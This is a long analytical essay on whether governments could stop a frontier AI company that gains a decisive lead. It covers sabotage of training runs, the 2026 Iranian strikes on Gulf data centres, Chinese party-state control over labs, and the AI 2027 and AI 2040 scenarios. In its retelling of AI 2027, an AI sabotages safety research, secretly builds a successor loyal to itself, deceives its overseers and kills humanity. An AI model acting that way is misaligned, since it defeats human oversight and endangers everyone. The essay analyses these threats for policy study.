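If diplomacy failed, a rival could try to slow the company down in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues mention covert operations that degrade training runs. Harris and Harris warn that a manufacturer could also tamper with components made in China before they reached an American data centre.

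The best-studied example of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. The operation took years to prepare and destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Obama administration officials estimated that it set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics argued that it caused almost no delay, because Iran replaced the broken machines within months and was soon producing more enriched uranium than before.

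A delay a third as long as the official estimate would erase a company's six-month lead. However, the company could recover from an attack on its software faster than Iran could build centrifuges, because it could return to a saved copy of its model. The length of the delay would depend on how soon its engineers noticed the attack. If they discovered after three weeks that someone had been corrupting a training run, they would lose those three weeks and then have to work out what else the intruder had tampered with. This could be especially damaging to a company that was using its lead to work on alignment, because its researchers would have to determine whether a model was behaving strangely because of their own training methods or because a foreign government had interfered.

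Covert attacks are also hard to punish. The introduction to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and even assassination might remain secret, which undermines any threat of retaliation. A company's engineers might spend weeks mistaking sabotage for an ordinary bug before anyone thought to tell the government.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, early in its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages disrupted banking and payments.

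Iran published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it planned to strike, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By early August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres, including an Iranian site that American forces hit in response, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran struck Amazon in Bahrain again on 21 July and claimed to have destroyed its main hub there with cruise missiles.

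Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), and Amazon gave no date for their recovery (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). Some customers lost data permanently (Tangermann, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, 2026). Fairly cheap weapons had put expensive buildings out of use for more than six months, longer than many of the leads that Greenblatt considers realistic for a company acting alone.

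Owners can do little to prevent this. An insurance executive told CNN that data centres are essentially giant warehouses full of costly equipment and are difficult to harden against bombs and drones. The industry relies on spare capacity elsewhere, and Amazon as a whole kept operating because its customers could move to other regions. A frontier lab could keep copies of its weights elsewhere just as easily, but it might struggle to replace the computers, since its largest training runs need huge numbers of chips working together.

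The Gulf strikes are poor evidence that China would bomb a lab in the United States. Iran was already at war and hit buildings in smaller neighbouring countries, whereas China would be starting a war with a nuclear power. The strikes do show that a government under severe pressure may treat a private company's computers as a military target.

### What a company cannot do for itself

The RAND collection sets out Karl Mueller's three ways for a state to avert an attack on its AI projects. The state can make the attack likely to fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or offer the attacker something for holding back. A company can only partly do the first. Its security is usually weaker than a government laboratory's, and competition gives it reasons not to improve it. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that he thought the company's leaders expected only a mild punishment for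 bad security, whereas fixing it might make them lose the race.

An international workforce and data centres in several countries also give a rival more ways to target a company. Bostrom suggested spreading data centres abroad to make seizure by the host government harder, but Amazon's experience shows that a rival can strike a site in a small country without attacking the United States itself. The small country may have no good way to respond.

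The company cannot lawfully threaten to punish anyone. It could offer China a share of the benefits or access to its safety research, but export controls might prohibit it from delivering what it offered.

The company therefore needs its host government's protection, and the government will want a lot in return. Officials who might have to risk a war over a company's data centres have good reason to ask what it is building, who works there and whether its plans will provoke an attack, and to forbid plans that would. The Commerce Department aimed its June 2026 controls on Anthropic at foreign rivals, but they burdened the company itself.

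A company can earn protection by working for the armed forces, but this can also make it a more attractive target. Iran said it hit Bahrain again because Amazon supplied cloud services to American military intelligence. The American armed forces run the unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States exposed the Gulf's data centres to attack by putting them to military use.

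Refusing military work might not keep a company safe either. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that from Iran's point of view Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". A company that refused military work could still be a target and have less government protection. It would also need that protection more as its lead grew, so its bargaining position with its government would be weakest when it was ready to attempt a private exit.

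### Allies and middle powers

Friendly countries face a different problem because they depend on the company but cannot give it orders. The June directive cut off Anthropic's users outside the United States along with everyone else. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Fortune (2026) that this was "a great move for China", which has its own chips and software. An ally that feared losing access again could buy Chinese models instead. This threat might worry an American company with close competitors much more than one that was far ahead of everyone.

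A few countries control something the company needs. The Dutch firm ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes most of the world's advanced memory. Withholding either would slow the next generation of data centres over several years but would barely affect those already running. Doing so would also mean an open break with Washington. A country that hosts some of the company's computers could act much faster, by sending in the police or cutting the power, but only against the part of the company on its territory.

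Middle powers may therefore have the most influence through the US government, which wants their bases, markets and support against China. But they would first need to know about the company's plans, and they are less likely than China to have spies inside an American lab.

### What the November chip rule changes

A new American rule made it harder for China to catch up peacefully. Chinese companies had been avoiding a ban on importing advanced American chips by renting them in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China have needed a licence for such chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers. The Commerce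 Department bureau that issued the rule said it was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The rule came as American labs were getting better at blocking distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that Chinese developers are losing both advantages at once. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI may have to delay its next flagship model until 2027, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

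This could make theft less useful to China and sabotage more attractive. If Moonshot's releases came half as often and each brought as much progress as before, its pace would halve. Suppose the rule cut a Chinese lab's pace from 75% of the American leader's to 37.5%. After a theft, the American company would need less than ten months to rebuild a six-month lead, instead of two years. Sabotage would remain as useful as before, because it slows the leader however few chips the rival has. Chinese companies that can no longer rent computers abroad also have less reason to care whether those data centres survive.

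The rule might also give the two governments something to negotiate about. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported the foreign ministry's objection in those words. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also said it hoped to settle the dispute through talks. The United States could offer to relax the rule in exchange for limits on the most dangerous AI development, with inspections on both sides. Such a deal would probably bind American labs too, so a company hoping to use its lead alone would have to stop with the others.

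## Whether a Chinese company could act apart from the party-state

A Chinese lab could also gain a decisive lead, although this is less likely while Chinese models trail American ones. Many people think such a lab could not act apart from the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs. To stop an American lab, officials have to find out what it has built, choose a law that fits and perhaps defend their order in court. On this view, Chinese officials need not discover or seize anything, because they can already tell a company what to do.

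Party-state control doesn't require China to nationalize its AI labs. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need than Washington to take a company over, because it has many other ways to steer one.

### Control from inside the company

The party's constitution calls for a party organization in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires the company to support it. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee has no formal veto, and its secretary is often a manager chosen by the founder, so the information it gives the party is perhaps not very independent of the founder.

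State investors sometimes buy a tiny shareholding with special rights, known as a golden share. In April 2021, a company owned by several state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. By comparison, Senator Sanders's proposal would take half of an American company's shares as well as seats on its board.

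The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organization and citizen to assist state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Legal scholars disagree about whether the law could force a company to spy abroad, but its effect at home is clearer. If the security services asked a lab about an unreleased model, the lab would have no obvious grounds to refuse and might not be able to tell anyone about the request.

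### Registration, money and chips

Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which includes nearly every chatbot, before offering it to the Chinese public. The company tests the model first. A 2024 technical standard specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Officials then run their own tests.

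The risks listed in the standard mostly concern politics, discrimination, privacy and commercial abuses, so a model could pass without officials learning whether it can do AI research. The registration rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public, which leaves much the same gap as America's voluntary tests.

State money gives officials influence over the labs that need it. In March 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) into Zhipu, the lab now better known as Z.ai. DeepSeek didn't need state money at first because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the lab from his hedge fund.

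The Chinese government has some control over the computing power that every lab needs. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The Cairo Review reports that the government is pushing state-owned companies to invest in more computing power, and that the current five-year plan provides for monitoring and allocating it nationally. The American chip rule of November 2026 may strengthen this control, since a lab that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia will depend more on data centres that Chinese officials can direct.

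### Ant Group

The best-known use of this power was against Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded. In October 2020 Ant was about to raise more than $34 billion in the largest share sale in history, and the securities regulator had given its final approval. On 24 October Ma told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks thought like pawnshops and that regulators were stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale.

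Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba, the online retailer he had also founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). Alibaba publicly accepted the penalty and thanked the government for its regulation. Officials made Ant restructure under the central bank's supervision, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control, cutting his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%. Ant remained a private company throughout.

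Ant was one of the most valuable private companies in the world and had about a billion users, but this did not protect it. The case also shows that officials may quickly reverse an approval, since Ant's lasted 13 days. But officials did not have to discover anything, because Ma had made his challenge in front of an audience and Ant had described its business in a long published prospectus.

### Passports and travel

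In March 2025, soon after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports and that provincial officials were screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leaders.

Restrictions that had looked specific to one lab became a policy. InternetUA's *They Fear a Technology Leak* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says the authorities have restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, since early 2026. In September they began telling some executives of AI and chip companies that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. *Ever Wider Controls* (Wu, 2026) describes a system of approvals rather than a complete ban, and says officials plan to extend it to more people.

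New exit rules gave the restrictions a firmer legal basis. Since 15 September 2026, the government has been able to stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders would not know how widely officials would apply the rules until they had used them.

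These travel limits would prevent a company attempting a private exit from moving its key people to a friendlier country. They would also make it hard to negotiate privately with a foreign competitor. Executives have another reason to avoid disputes with officials if their children need those officials' permission to go on holiday.

### Manus

Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, made Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as research and web browsing. After raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark in May 2025, the start-up closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought the company in late December for more than $2 billion.

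China opened an investigation soon after Meta announced its purchase of Manus, and in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo it. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. On 11 August, Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again. It would delete data that some of them had generated since the day of the sale, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

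Manus had left China, and Meta said its purchase of the company was entirely lawful, but both obeyed a Chinese order. Beijing's influence over Meta probably came partly from advertising, because Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024. Chinese officials intervened even though Manus's product was an agent that ran on other companies' models, so they would be very unlikely to let a frontier lab leave.

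But the order came about four months after the purchase, and the separation took almost four more months, which is long enough for a company to use up a short lead.

### Summonses and export rules in 2026

In June and July 2026, the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their AI models, including ones they had not yet released. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says officials also discussed restricting who could fund AI start-ups and making any leak of a company's AI technology a national security offence.

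In October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) took milder measures. It published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, and required companies to register certain exports of them immediately. Registration covers licensing a technology for use abroad and selling the company that owns it to foreigners, as happened with Manus. But the ministry exempted technology that is already public. Xie and Huang (2026), in *Commerce Ministry Explains Revised Export Catalogue*, report that open-source releases would get nearly automatic licences, and that foreigners could keep using even restricted models online.

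DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that companies could keep selling as usual (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

The Commerce Ministry said it had consulted leading companies before publishing the draft (iFeng, *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions*, 2026), and some of them may have helped soften it. But Beijing has its own reasons to let Chinese models spread, so the softer draft is only weak evidence that the labs can resist the party-state.

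The internet regulator acted more sharply in September, when it summoned seven Chinese labs that Anthropic had accused in a report of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. Within 12 days of the report's publication, the regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot for possible leaks of sensitive user data to Anthropic, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator can order a product off the market without going to court (Stan 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). As of late September, it had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on a penalty.

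### What officials might not know

The party-state's power to command a Chinese company may not be enough to prevent it from acting independently, because officials also need to know what to command. The September investigation suggests that they don't always know. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek had made more than 12 million exchanges with Claude in 14 days in July, yet the regulator seems to have begun its inquiry only after an American company described them publicly. Officials may have known about the exchanges earlier and not minded, but they may also have missed them.

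Suppose, for illustration, that the Chinese government is 95% likely to want to stop a company and 95% likely to be able to, while the American government is 80% likely on each. If each government has a 60% chance of acting in time, the Chinese company has a 54% chance of being stopped and the American one a 38% chance. Even if the Chinese government were certain to want to act and certain to be able to, the chance could not rise above 60%, because officials might find out too late to use their authority.

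Private companies build most of the leading Chinese models, and the founders know much more about these models than officials do. The government chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek as its first national AI champions in 2017, before DeepSeek existed. The premier, Li Qiang, invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting on the day the company released R1, which suggests that officials notice a public success quickly. It is much weaker evidence that they would notice a model that a lab keeps to itself.

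Local officials could also delay the news. Officials in a city that has invested in a lab want it to succeed, and may not want Beijing to move its researchers or give its chips to a competitor. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new coronavirus, when the central government badly needed such warnings. Local officials might similarly hold back news about a lab for a few weeks, but the lab would then depend on those officials, who are also part of the party-state.

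Giving orders does not guarantee good results either. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips, and the model came out late. Officials apparently tolerated this. The Cairo Review argues that they generally want to keep the labs' researchers and commercial drive, which gives a successful lab some room to bargain over how it works. The lab still has no right to refuse a direct order.

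### Publishing the weights

A Chinese company could put its model beyond the state's control by releasing the weights. Once people around the world have copied them, no regulator can take them back, although officials could still punish whoever uploaded them. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was already available to download when the commerce ministry proposed its export controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

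Publishing the model would be an odd kind of private exit, because it would give the company's lead to everyone, including the people the company most feared. If the model could help with cyberattacks or build its own successors, releasing it might start the catastrophe the exit was supposed to prevent. Releasing only safety methods would make more sense, and the draft rules would make that fairly easy.

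The Chinese government may become less permissive about open models. At a discussion in May 2026, Chinese legal experts proposed simple registration for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and, for the most sensitive frontier models, either a ban on release or a rule keeping them inside China. A company near a decisive strategic advantage would have a model in that last category.

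### The Chinese and American systems compared

The US government's powers over AI companies became more like China's during 2026, although it mostly used them case by case.

| | China | United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Compulsory registration and tests | Voluntary tests, with export controls as a threat |
| Informal pressure | Summonses and private instructions | Calls and requests, as with GPT-5.6 |
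| Staff | Some need approval to travel, as do some of their families | Foreign staff can lose access to a model |
| Shares | Small stakes with board seats in some companies | Proposals for stakes in the leading labs |
| Models kept inside the company | No general registration rule, but officials can give orders | No general rule; officials need a law that fits |
| Open refusal | Rare and dangerous | Possible, though it can be very expensive |

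When a government orders a company to stop, the American and Chinese systems may produce similar results. Anthropic and OpenAI both complied with such orders in June 2026. China is also not obviously faster, since American officials took three days to restrict Fable 5, while Chinese regulators took ten days after Ma's speech to stop Ant's share sale.

The difference is much larger when a government wants a company to do something the company thinks is wrong. Anthropic could publicly refuse the Pentagon's terms and go to court, though it lost business as a result. A Chinese lab that refused the armed forces would risk its leaders' freedom as well as its revenue. But the Cairo Review notes that there is no evidence of Chinese AI labs being deeply involved in military work, whereas several American labs supply the Pentagon. Chinese labs may therefore have had fewer such demands to refuse.

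Courts and newspapers also affect what outsiders learn. Press reports and Anthropic's lawsuits revealed much of the American government's reasoning. An American researcher who thinks a lab is hiding something dangerous can talk to Congress, the press or, in California, a state office. A Chinese researcher can tell the party but might go to prison for telling a foreign reporter, so if the party approved of the lab's work, the rest of the world might hear nothing.

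The Cairo Review expects Washington and Beijing to make opposite mistakes. Washington may leave its labs too free until a crisis forces it to improvise, while Beijing may gradually control its labs so tightly that they stop producing their best work. It says Beijing might go beyond steering its labs if one became indispensable while resisting guidance, or if a military crisis broke out over Taiwan. Even then, it expects officials to begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and control over the lab's computing power, and to take formal ownership only as a last step.

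This also matters to an American company whose plan depends on persuading its competitors to pause. A Chinese lab might share the American company's fears and still be unable to promise anything. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that several Chinese technology companies declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress in July 2026, which observers took as a sign of Beijing's caution. An agreement between the labs would need the party's approval, and the party would probably want to hear from the American government before giving it.

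## How published scenarios and wargames play out

In a real crisis, a leading company, its government and a rival state would all react to one another, perhaps within weeks. Several groups have tried to work out what would happen, either by writing month-by-month scenarios or by running wargames in which people play the different roles. In the best-known scenario, the US government never nationalizes the leading company, but the company doesn't get to use its lead alone.

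### The company and the state in AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing their best guess at how superhuman AI would arrive. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up research on the next.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | What the US government does | What China does |
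|---|---|---|---|
| Mid to late 2026 | Agent-1, which makes research 50% faster | The Defense Department quietly expands its contracts | Starts to merge its companies' AI research |
| January and February 2027 | Agent-2, which triples the speed of research | Hears about the model from OpenBrain and tightens the security terms in its contract | Steals the weights of Agent-2 |
| March to May 2027 | Agent-3, which codes better than any human | Requires security clearances for the staff | Works on running the stolen model efficiently |
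| August 2027 | An improved Agent-3, which makes research 25 times as fast | Plans how it could take competitors' data centres and attack Chinese ones | Debates another theft, or action against Taiwan |
| September and October 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | Sets up a joint committee with the company after a leak | Joins other countries in demanding a pause |

In AI 2027, officials learn about the Agent-2 model because its developer, OpenBrain, tells them. The company reasons that almost no one but the executive branch could stop it, and that officials might find out anyway and resent the secrecy. By January 2027 a few dozen officials know what the model can do, as do the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. Noticing a hidden model, the slowest part of a real government's response, therefore takes almost no time in the scenario. A company seeking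 decisive strategic advantage for itself might not tell the government.

In the AI 2027 scenario, someone at a February briefing suggests nationalizing OpenBrain. A staffer's memo gives the president options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. His advisers from the technology industry warn that a takeover would ruin the company that gives America its lead, so he settles for stricter security requirements. These come too late to stop Chinese hackers, who copy the company's model in fragments from about 25 servers in less than two hours, with help from an insider.

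The White House responds by placing military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. It also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little immediate damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. By August, DeepCent is working at half OpenBrain's pace and is two months behind. That gap is roughly what the difference in speed would produce. Two companies level in February would be three months apart after six months, but DeepCent has a spy inside OpenBrain for most of that time.

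In AI 2027, the government gains more control over OpenBrain through its contract with the company. Security clearance requirements force some foreign employees off the project, along with AI safety sympathizers, who officials fear might leak. In July, OpenBrain's competitors ask for regulations to slow it down, but the president already supports the company. The government later wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last Chinese spy.

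In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work. They want to stop using it, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is close behind. In October, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee only after the leak, through which officials and company leaders jointly run the project.

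Officials also consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but back down after employees protest. This is one of the less convincing moments in the story, because by October the humans at OpenBrain can barely follow the research, and a strike would harm the government much less than a year earlier. Perhaps officials back down because the protests are politically embarrassing when the public already distrusts the project.

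The government sets up the committee seven months after AI overtakes the best human coders, and two months before superintelligence in the faster of the story's two endings. The authors thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described. At five times the speed, the whole year's progress would take about ten weeks, so a government that still needed until October to set up a committee would be far too late.

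### Two votes apart

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two people's votes.

In *AI 2027*, if the committee keeps using Agent-4, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust by making sure its members see reassuring evidence and nothing alarming. By the end of 2027, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress are talking to Agent-5 for hours a day. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because he thinks America is winning. By mid-2028 officials still have to approve major decisions, but they almost always approve what Agent-5 recommends, and eventually the AI kills everyone.

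In this version, neither the state nor the company holds power at the end. The government has people on the committee, on the security team and in every important meeting, but all of them depend on the system they are supposed to oversee. METR took a similar risk on a smaller scale when it used Anthropic's AI to help assess Anthropic.

In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", outside researchers question isolated copies of OpenBrain's model Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies. The committee shuts the model down. To protect OpenBrain's lead while it builds a safer model, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close five competitors' AGI projects and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

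The competitors' leaders agree to this partly in return for a place in the project. Their consent makes the plan more plausible, because the Act no longer lets the president requisition property.

The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Every member can read the logs of what the others ask the AI, which makes it hard for any of them to plot against the rest. The United States and China sign a treaty in 2028, after negotiations that their AI systems largely steer. People become rich and the 2028 election is reasonably fair, but a very small group controls the most powerful technology in the world. When a candidate proposes giving Congress control, the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow.

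The slowdown ending is closest to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a merged national project, though the merger happens only after the company has nearly lost control of its model. It is also a form of soft nationalization, since OpenBrain keeps its owners. Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not recommend either ending.

### What the authors have since revised

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, a lab would have an automated coder in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario. Their November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 also fits the scenario, so the scenario's dates have held up better than seemed likely a year earlier.

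The forecast about China has been much less accurate. In the story, the Chinese government begins merging the country's AI research in mid-2026 and sends most of its new chips to one enormous site beside a nuclear power plant. Lifland and colleagues concluded that this had not happened, and that they would probably have heard if it had. They still thought the story was about right that the best Chinese models were six months behind and that China had about 12% of the world's AI computing power.

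This mistake affects the rest of the plot, because the American cyberattacks fail as a result of China having moved so much of its computing to a single well-defended site. If Chinese labs are still separate companies in ordinary data centres, the United States might be able to slow them down much more, and a leading American company might keep its lead for longer. The Chinese government might still merge the labs after a shock.

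The story also overestimated security, with OpenBrain protected against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents, although their protection of model weights might be better than their security in general. By their own measure, their biggest error was expecting AI to rise much faster than it did among the issues Americans named as important, though they suspect they chose a poor survey.

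### A deal in place of a winner

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a very different scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the US and Chinese governments agree to slow down AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation and considers it plausible enough to aim for. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. It would also make AI companies open about everything except their model weights, which would let outsiders check what the companies said about their own work.

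In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed to the new scenario, describes how the deal comes about. After several alarming AI models, the US government becomes convinced that it is losing control. Officials fear that China will overtake the US if it slows down alone, so the president proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

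The deal does not require the two governments to trust each other. They first take control of the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They then use sales records and other evidence to track down existing chips, and the authors estimate that this could find 98.5% of them. Those chips go to licensed data centres that inspectors from both countries can visit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

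Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models in these data centres. But the models may not exceed a capability limit, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the countries stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and spend several years using it to work on alignment.

A company could therefore stay private until 2040, but it could not build a decisive lead without breaking the rules, so its government would not need to own it. The remaining danger is a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found. The authors calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive strategic advantage, which is one reason they don't want the pause to be permanent. Another is that arms control agreements tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, lasted only a few years.

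The authors deliberately made the American government wiser than they expect, while everyone else behaves more or less normally. The story therefore helps show what a competent government could do, but it is poor evidence of how the actual one would act. Kokotajlo conceded to Axios that the people he was advising would probably not listen.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought it had left out the obvious outcome, in which the US government takes over the companies. In the scenario, both presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI. The reader argued that a takeover would beat all of these because it is simple to explain and many voters dislike the companies. The reader also doubted that Washington could make a deal with China about superintelligence and still leave the technology in private hands.

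The first point is good, especially after the summer 2026 proposals for public ownership. The second is weaker, because Chinese inspectors would need to know where the chips are and how they are being used, and the law could require a private owner to let them in. But a president who had just told the public that AI was dangerous enough to need a treaty with China might struggle to explain why shareholders should keep the profits.

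Some scenario writers doubt that anyone will gain a decisive lead. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025 that differ in how fast AI improves and how few organizations control it. In one, called the Plateau, models in 2026 still fail at basic reasoning, a shortage of data limits progress and American investment stalls. By 2027 the most interesting work is on small, cheap models that people run locally. No government would need to seize a company in that world. The scenario was badly wrong about 2026, though progress could still slow later.

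### What happens when people play it out

No government buys or seizes the leading American company in either ending of *AI 2027* or in *AI 2040*, and no company ends up as the sole winner. China steals a model in both endings of *AI 2027*, and neither great power bombs the other's data centres to stop its AI. But largely the same people wrote all three versions, so the scenarios are weak evidence of how likely each outcome is. Wargames involve more people, who can make choices the designers did not expect.

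The longest-running of these games is Intelligence Rising, in which players represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would transform the world. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and its designers gave it firmer rules the following year. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years.

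The games' facilitators noticed that races between the teams were destabilizing, and that players often reached international agreements but had difficulty maintaining them. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Players also had trouble reconciling companies' interests with those of their governments. These observations are general patterns rather than counts of outcomes, so they don't show the share of games in which a government took over a company, a rival used force or a company finished alone.

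The games also began in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Early players had to imagine that the public, Congress and the Pentagon cared a great deal about AI companies. Players today have already seen that interest in the news, and might make different choices.

The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises, and about 25 of them informed *AI 2027*. The players represent governments, frontier labs and the AI safety community, among others. Another player represents the AI and draws its goals at random, so the AI may be loyal, hostile or something in between. *AI 2027* gives no breakdown of how those 25 exercises ended.

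Two later exercises show how much the result can depend on the starting assumptions. In one, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, much as in *AI 2040*. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had those qualities instead and was determined to prevent both a catastrophe and American dominance, but the AIs won easily. China had much less leverage than the United States, which fits the view that an American company's own government is better placed to stop it than a foreign one. But each version was run only once and could easily have gone differently with other players.

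RAND's exercises cover only the government's side. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, each with different players. Exercises in the series last two hours and have 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. In Robot Insurgency, the participants played the senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

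The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on the United States that nobody could trace. After a week of game time, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were behind it and were spreading through the world's computers. At each stage, the players had to recommend a response to the president.

The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed for the attack. Those who suspected China proposed actions that would have made no sense, or caused harm, if terrorists or a rogue AI were responsible. The players also thought that the government could not investigate the attack properly on its own. Most AI experts work for private companies, and officials would need the owners of the affected networks to tell them what the AI was doing. Many players concluded that unless the government already had a plan, secure communications and backup systems, it might be too late to respond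 effectively.

This supports the argument that officials would depend on the companies in a crisis. A government that could not tell whether an attack came from China, an escaped model or a lab's own executives might punish the wrong one or lose days deciding. But the exercise could not show whether officials would take over a lab or a lab would resist, because nobody played a lab and each run ended with advice to the president, before anyone carried it out.

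### Why many games do not make a probability

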